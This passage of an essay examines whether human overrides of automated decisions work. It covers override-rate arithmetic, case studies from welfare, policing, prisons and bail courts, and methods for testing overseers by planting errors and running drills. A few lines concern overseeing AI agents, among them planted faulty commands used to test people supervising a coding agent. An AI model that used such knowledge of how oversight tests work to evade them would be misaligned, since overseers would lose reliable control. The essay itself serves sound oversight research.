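The opposing argument is that people also refuse for bad reasons, and a right to refuse would protect them too. In March 1914, nearly 60 British cavalry officers in Ireland said they would accept dismissal rather than move against opponents of the Irish self-government that the elected government was trying to introduce. Prejudice can also influence ordinary decisions. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject the scoring system's lenient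 recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Spreading a decision among many people can reduce this problem. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 officers. Each has a 5% chance of refusing a proper order for a bad reason and a 50% chance of refusing an abusive one. If a single refusal blocks the order, they will block 64% of proper orders. If five refusals are needed, they will block only about 0.3% of proper orders and still block more than 99% of abusive ones.

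Now suppose automation reduces the 20 officers to two. No rule for two officers works as well as the rule for 20. If either can block an order, they stop 75% of abusive orders but also almost 10% of proper ones. If both have to refuse, they stop only 25% of abusive orders.

These figures apply only if the officers decide independently. A leader who chooses all 20 for their loyalty has much less to fear from them, and officers who share a prejudice may block a proper order together. Twenty copies of the same AI model would be more like one officer, because they would tend to obey or refuse together.

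## Testing whether an override works

An organisation can give its staff evidence, time and the authority to refuse, and still not know whether they refuse in the right cases. Often the only figure it has is the override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that staff change. That rate alone does not show whether people are in control, though a manager may cite a high one as evidence that they are, and a critic a low one as evidence that they are not.

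The override rate doesn't show whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong, and staff overrule it 500 times, a rate of 5%. If 400 of those overrides correct errors and the other 100 overturn correct decisions, 100 errors remain and the total is 200 wrong decisions. If staff instead choose cases at random, they correct about 25 errors, miss 475 and overturn 475 correct decisions. That makes about 950 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as if staff had not intervened.

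In general, if the machine makes *E* errors, staff overrule it *O* times, and *C* of those overrides correct an error, then:

wrong decisions afterwards = *E* + *O* − 2*C*

Overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right. The override rate also limits how many errors staff can correct, because each override corrects at most one. If a machine is wrong in 5% of cases and staff change only 1% of its decisions, at least 4% of the decisions must still be wrong.

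### Three systems that staff rarely overrule

Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's group. These obstacles are better evidence of a weak override than the low rate is, because a very accurate questionnaire would also have led to few overrides.

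Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman's current or former partner will attack her again. Officers can raise the system's risk score, but a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that an algorithm is in effect making the decision.

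*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed. VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These ratings show that the algorithm missed serious danger, but not whether officers had information that should have led them to raise the scores. According to Spain's interior ministry, 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score reported further harm. A useful test would compare how often officers raised the scores of women who were later harmed with how often they raised the scores of other women. *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the government has since updated the programme, so the older figures may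 not describe current practice.

Catalan prisons use the RisCanvi algorithm to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending. Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, quotes an official, Jordi Camps, as saying that staff change the algorithm's result in only 1% of cases. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Camps says that staff and algorithm agree in "95% of cases, if not more". Neither figure shows whether staff adjust their answers beforehand to avoid a result they expect to disagree with. They could do this because they enter the ratings from which RisCanvi calculates the risk.

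An official audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), makes it possible to estimate how many wrong ratings staff could correct. On the longer version of the questionnaire, RisCanvi did not give a high-risk rating to 72% of the prisoners who later returned to prison for a violent crime, and gave one to 10% of those who did not. About 7% of the released prisoners in the data returned for a violent crime, so roughly 14% of the ratings were wrong in this sense. Staff who change 1% of ratings would leave at least 13% wrong, even if every change corrected an error.

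That doesn't make the staff careless, because nobody knows at the time who will reoffend. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items of information predict about as well as the algorithm. Staff may agree with it because they have no better evidence.

### Whether people overrule the right cases

An assessor would normally have to arrange a set of wrong outputs that staff don't know about, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced one that researchers could study. The county's child-welfare screeners take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. It labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. Because of the fault,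 some of the data behind the scores were wrong, often showing zero where a family had a record.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls the tool had labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a call should have had the mandatory label, a displayed score more than 12 points too low made little difference to how likely they were to investigate it.

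The screeners did take the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of calls whose correct score was in the mandatory range, up from 58%, while the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But this was a study of past decisions, and a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the recalculated score, which could also be wrong about the child.

The evidence on bail judges is much less favourable to human overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges overruled it in 18% of cases. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while minimising "misconduct", meaning a failure to appear in court or a new arrest.

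These overrides are difficult to judge because when a judge jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a hearing. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Since some judges released many more people than others, the researchers could estimate how defendants with a given score would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm, assuming that both released the same share of defendants, so that a judge did not look less accurate merely for being more lenient.

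On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Judges who did better than the algorithm and judges who did worse overruled it at similar rates, so a court that monitored only those rates could not have told them apart.

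In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about someone else's arrest for a serious violent crime. But the more accurate group was only about six judges (10% of 62), too few to show reliably what good judges have in common.

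In a third comparison, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that used a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking ended up with employees who left sooner. Here a high override rate did go with worse results, although how long someone stays is only one measure of a good employee.

### Why the results differ

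The Allegheny screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had evidence that the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from the same report that showed the recommendation. That report contained some facts that the algorithm did not use, but most judges used them badly. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI's predictions helped radiologists on average only when the radiologists also received background information about the patient.

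The kind of error matters too. A zero in place of a family's record contradicts something a screener can check. Even with correct data, a bail algorithm will be wrong about some defendants, and the file may not show which ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether people were less likely to follow a faulty score, while the bail study tested whether overrides produced better results than always following the algorithm. The screeners could have passed the first test and failed the second. An assessor should therefore decide in advance whether the person is there to catch malfunctions or to improve on an algorithm that is working properly.

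Newer work has added more argument than measurement. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) draws on laws, audits and earlier research on VioGén and RisCanvi, and concludes that the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires does not work in practice. The obstacles he describes are plausible, but he did not measure how many errors staff catch.

### Planting errors and real alerts

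Instead of waiting for a real fault, an assessor can plant one. The basic test mixes alerts known to be false with ordinary work and counts how many the staff reject. Anthropic tested people supervising a coding agent this way, and kept the test safe by planting commands that could not run. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately showing screeners wrong scores in real child-abuse cases would be unethical, so an assessor in that setting should use closed cases.

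Staff who reject everything would pass this test, so the assessor also has to plant real alerts. These should include some that look doubtful, such as a past leak that only one detector picked up. The two sets of results measure how often staff catch the machine's errors and how often they block it when it is right.

A good result is stronger evidence when more errors are planted. If staff miss a share *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate reasonably consistent with a perfect score, about 3/*n*. The table shows the upper limit at 95% confidence when staff miss zero, one or three errors.

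| Errors planted | None missed | One missed | Three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 150 | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

The same rule applies to planted real alerts. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, staff catch 80% of its errors, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. The staff then do more good than harm only if they block fewer than about 4.2% of its correct decisions. A perfect score on 70 planted real alerts would be enough to show that they meet this limit, but 60 would be slightly too few.

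These limits apply only to errors like the planted ones and to the group as a whole. Testing people with 60 false alarms caused by fog reveals little about whether they would catch an error caused by a failed chip. If skill varies as much as it did among the bail judges, a good group average could hide individuals who miss nearly every error. Testing each of 62 judges with 60 errors would take 3,720 planted cases, so an assessor may have to test groups first and then retest the people who miss the most.

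When staff miss a planted error, the assessor should check whether an expert with unlimited time and the same screen can catch it. If the expert also misses it, the staff need better evidence more than they need training.

An assessor can also test an override without relying on errors, by giving two groups the same cases with opposite recommendations and measuring how far their decisions differ. Something similar happened in US immigration detention in June 2017, when a risk tool stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to overrule a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now made that recommendation much more often. Supervisors also reversed more of the officers' decisions to release. The officers may have treated the change as a new policy, so this wasn't a pure test of judgement, but it shows how closely their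 decisions followed the tool.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

### Drills, stop controls and the last refusal

A timed drill measures whether people can act before the deadline. The clock should start when the alert appears and stop when the dangerous action has stopped. Operators respond faster when they expect a drill than when they are dealing with several other alarms, so the drills should cover night shifts, busy periods and absences. Testers should report the share of responses that finished in time. The sample-size rule applies here too, so after 60 drills without a late response, the true late rate could still be as high as 5%.

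The assessor also has to test the stop mechanism separately from the person. At a plant, the assessor should check that the valve itself closes, because an indicator light can mislead, as one did at Three Mile Island. Engineers can often move an emergency valve partway without stopping the plant, which shows that it isn't stuck but not that it would close fully. A full test can wait for a planned shutdown. The test conditions also need to be realistic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the cut-off switches worked, but the pilots then could not turn the manual wheel at high speed.

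The equivalent test in an office is to follow an overruled decision to its end. If a clerk cancels a debt, the assessor should check that the demand letter doesn't go out anyway and that the next automatic run doesn't restore the debt. For software that acts through many servers, the test should cover actions already in the queue and any copies of the software running elsewhere.

Finally, the assessor should ask what happened to the last person who refused to follow the machine's recommendation. Managers and staff may give different answers, so the assessor should interview them separately and compare their accounts with rotas, appraisals and disciplinary records. It also helps to watch someone record an agreement and then a disagreement, to see whether disagreeing takes more work. Martínez Cristóbal describes officials who can accept a score without comment but have to write a detailed justification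 to reject it. If nobody remembers a refusal, the machine may have been right, and the planted errors can help show whether that is the reason.

These tests need repeating because people become less able to override a system when it rarely fails, as Bainbridge and Bauer both argue. A result from the first month may therefore be out of date after a year of correct alerts, and any major software update could introduce errors that earlier tests did not cover.

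### What the tests can miss

People behave differently when they know someone is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed. An announced inspection could similarly change how often people override the system, without revealing how they usually decide.

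Unannounced tests reduce this problem, but it is hard to choose how often to plant errors. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, staff will be more watchful than usual, and the results will look too good. If they are as rare as real ones, the test takes too long. Planting 60 errors at a rate of one in every 200 alerts takes 12,000 alerts, or 240 shifts for an operator who sees 50 alerts a shift.

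Staff who know that secret tests take place may also mistake a real event for a test. On 11 September 2001, when a civilian controller reported a hijacking to the US military's north-eastern air defence centre, the person who answered asked whether it was an exercise. Staff should therefore have to treat every alert as real, and someone outside the test should be able to confirm at once whether an alert is planted.

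Test data can also escape into live systems, as happened in 1979 when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's displays. Each planted alert should carry a tag that blocks it just before the first irreversible step, and the assessor should test that the block works before planting any alerts. Where an escape could start a war, a separate simulator is safer, though people may behave less naturally in it.

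Assessors cannot sample the rare events themselves. A simulated missile attack contains only the faults its designer imagined, and no participant believes their family is about to die. A perfect score on 300 such tests would suggest a failure rate of at most about 1% for faults of that kind under those conditions. The tests cannot measure the failure rate for faults that nobody imagined. A failed test is more informative, because people who miss an obvious planted error in a calm simulator are unlikely to do better in a real emergency.

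### Signs that an override is nominal

A low override rate is not on this list, because it is also what a reliable machine would produce. An assessor should investigate if:

- reviewers see only the machine's conclusion, or evidence that comes from the same source
- they accept planted errors about as often as correct outputs
- their decisions change when the recommendation changes, although the cases are the same
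- they approve long runs of cases faster than anyone could read them
- agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a written report or a supervisor's permission
- supervisors or the next automatic run routinely restore the machine's decision
- nobody has used the stop control under the conditions in which they would need it
- the last person to refuse in good faith suffered for it
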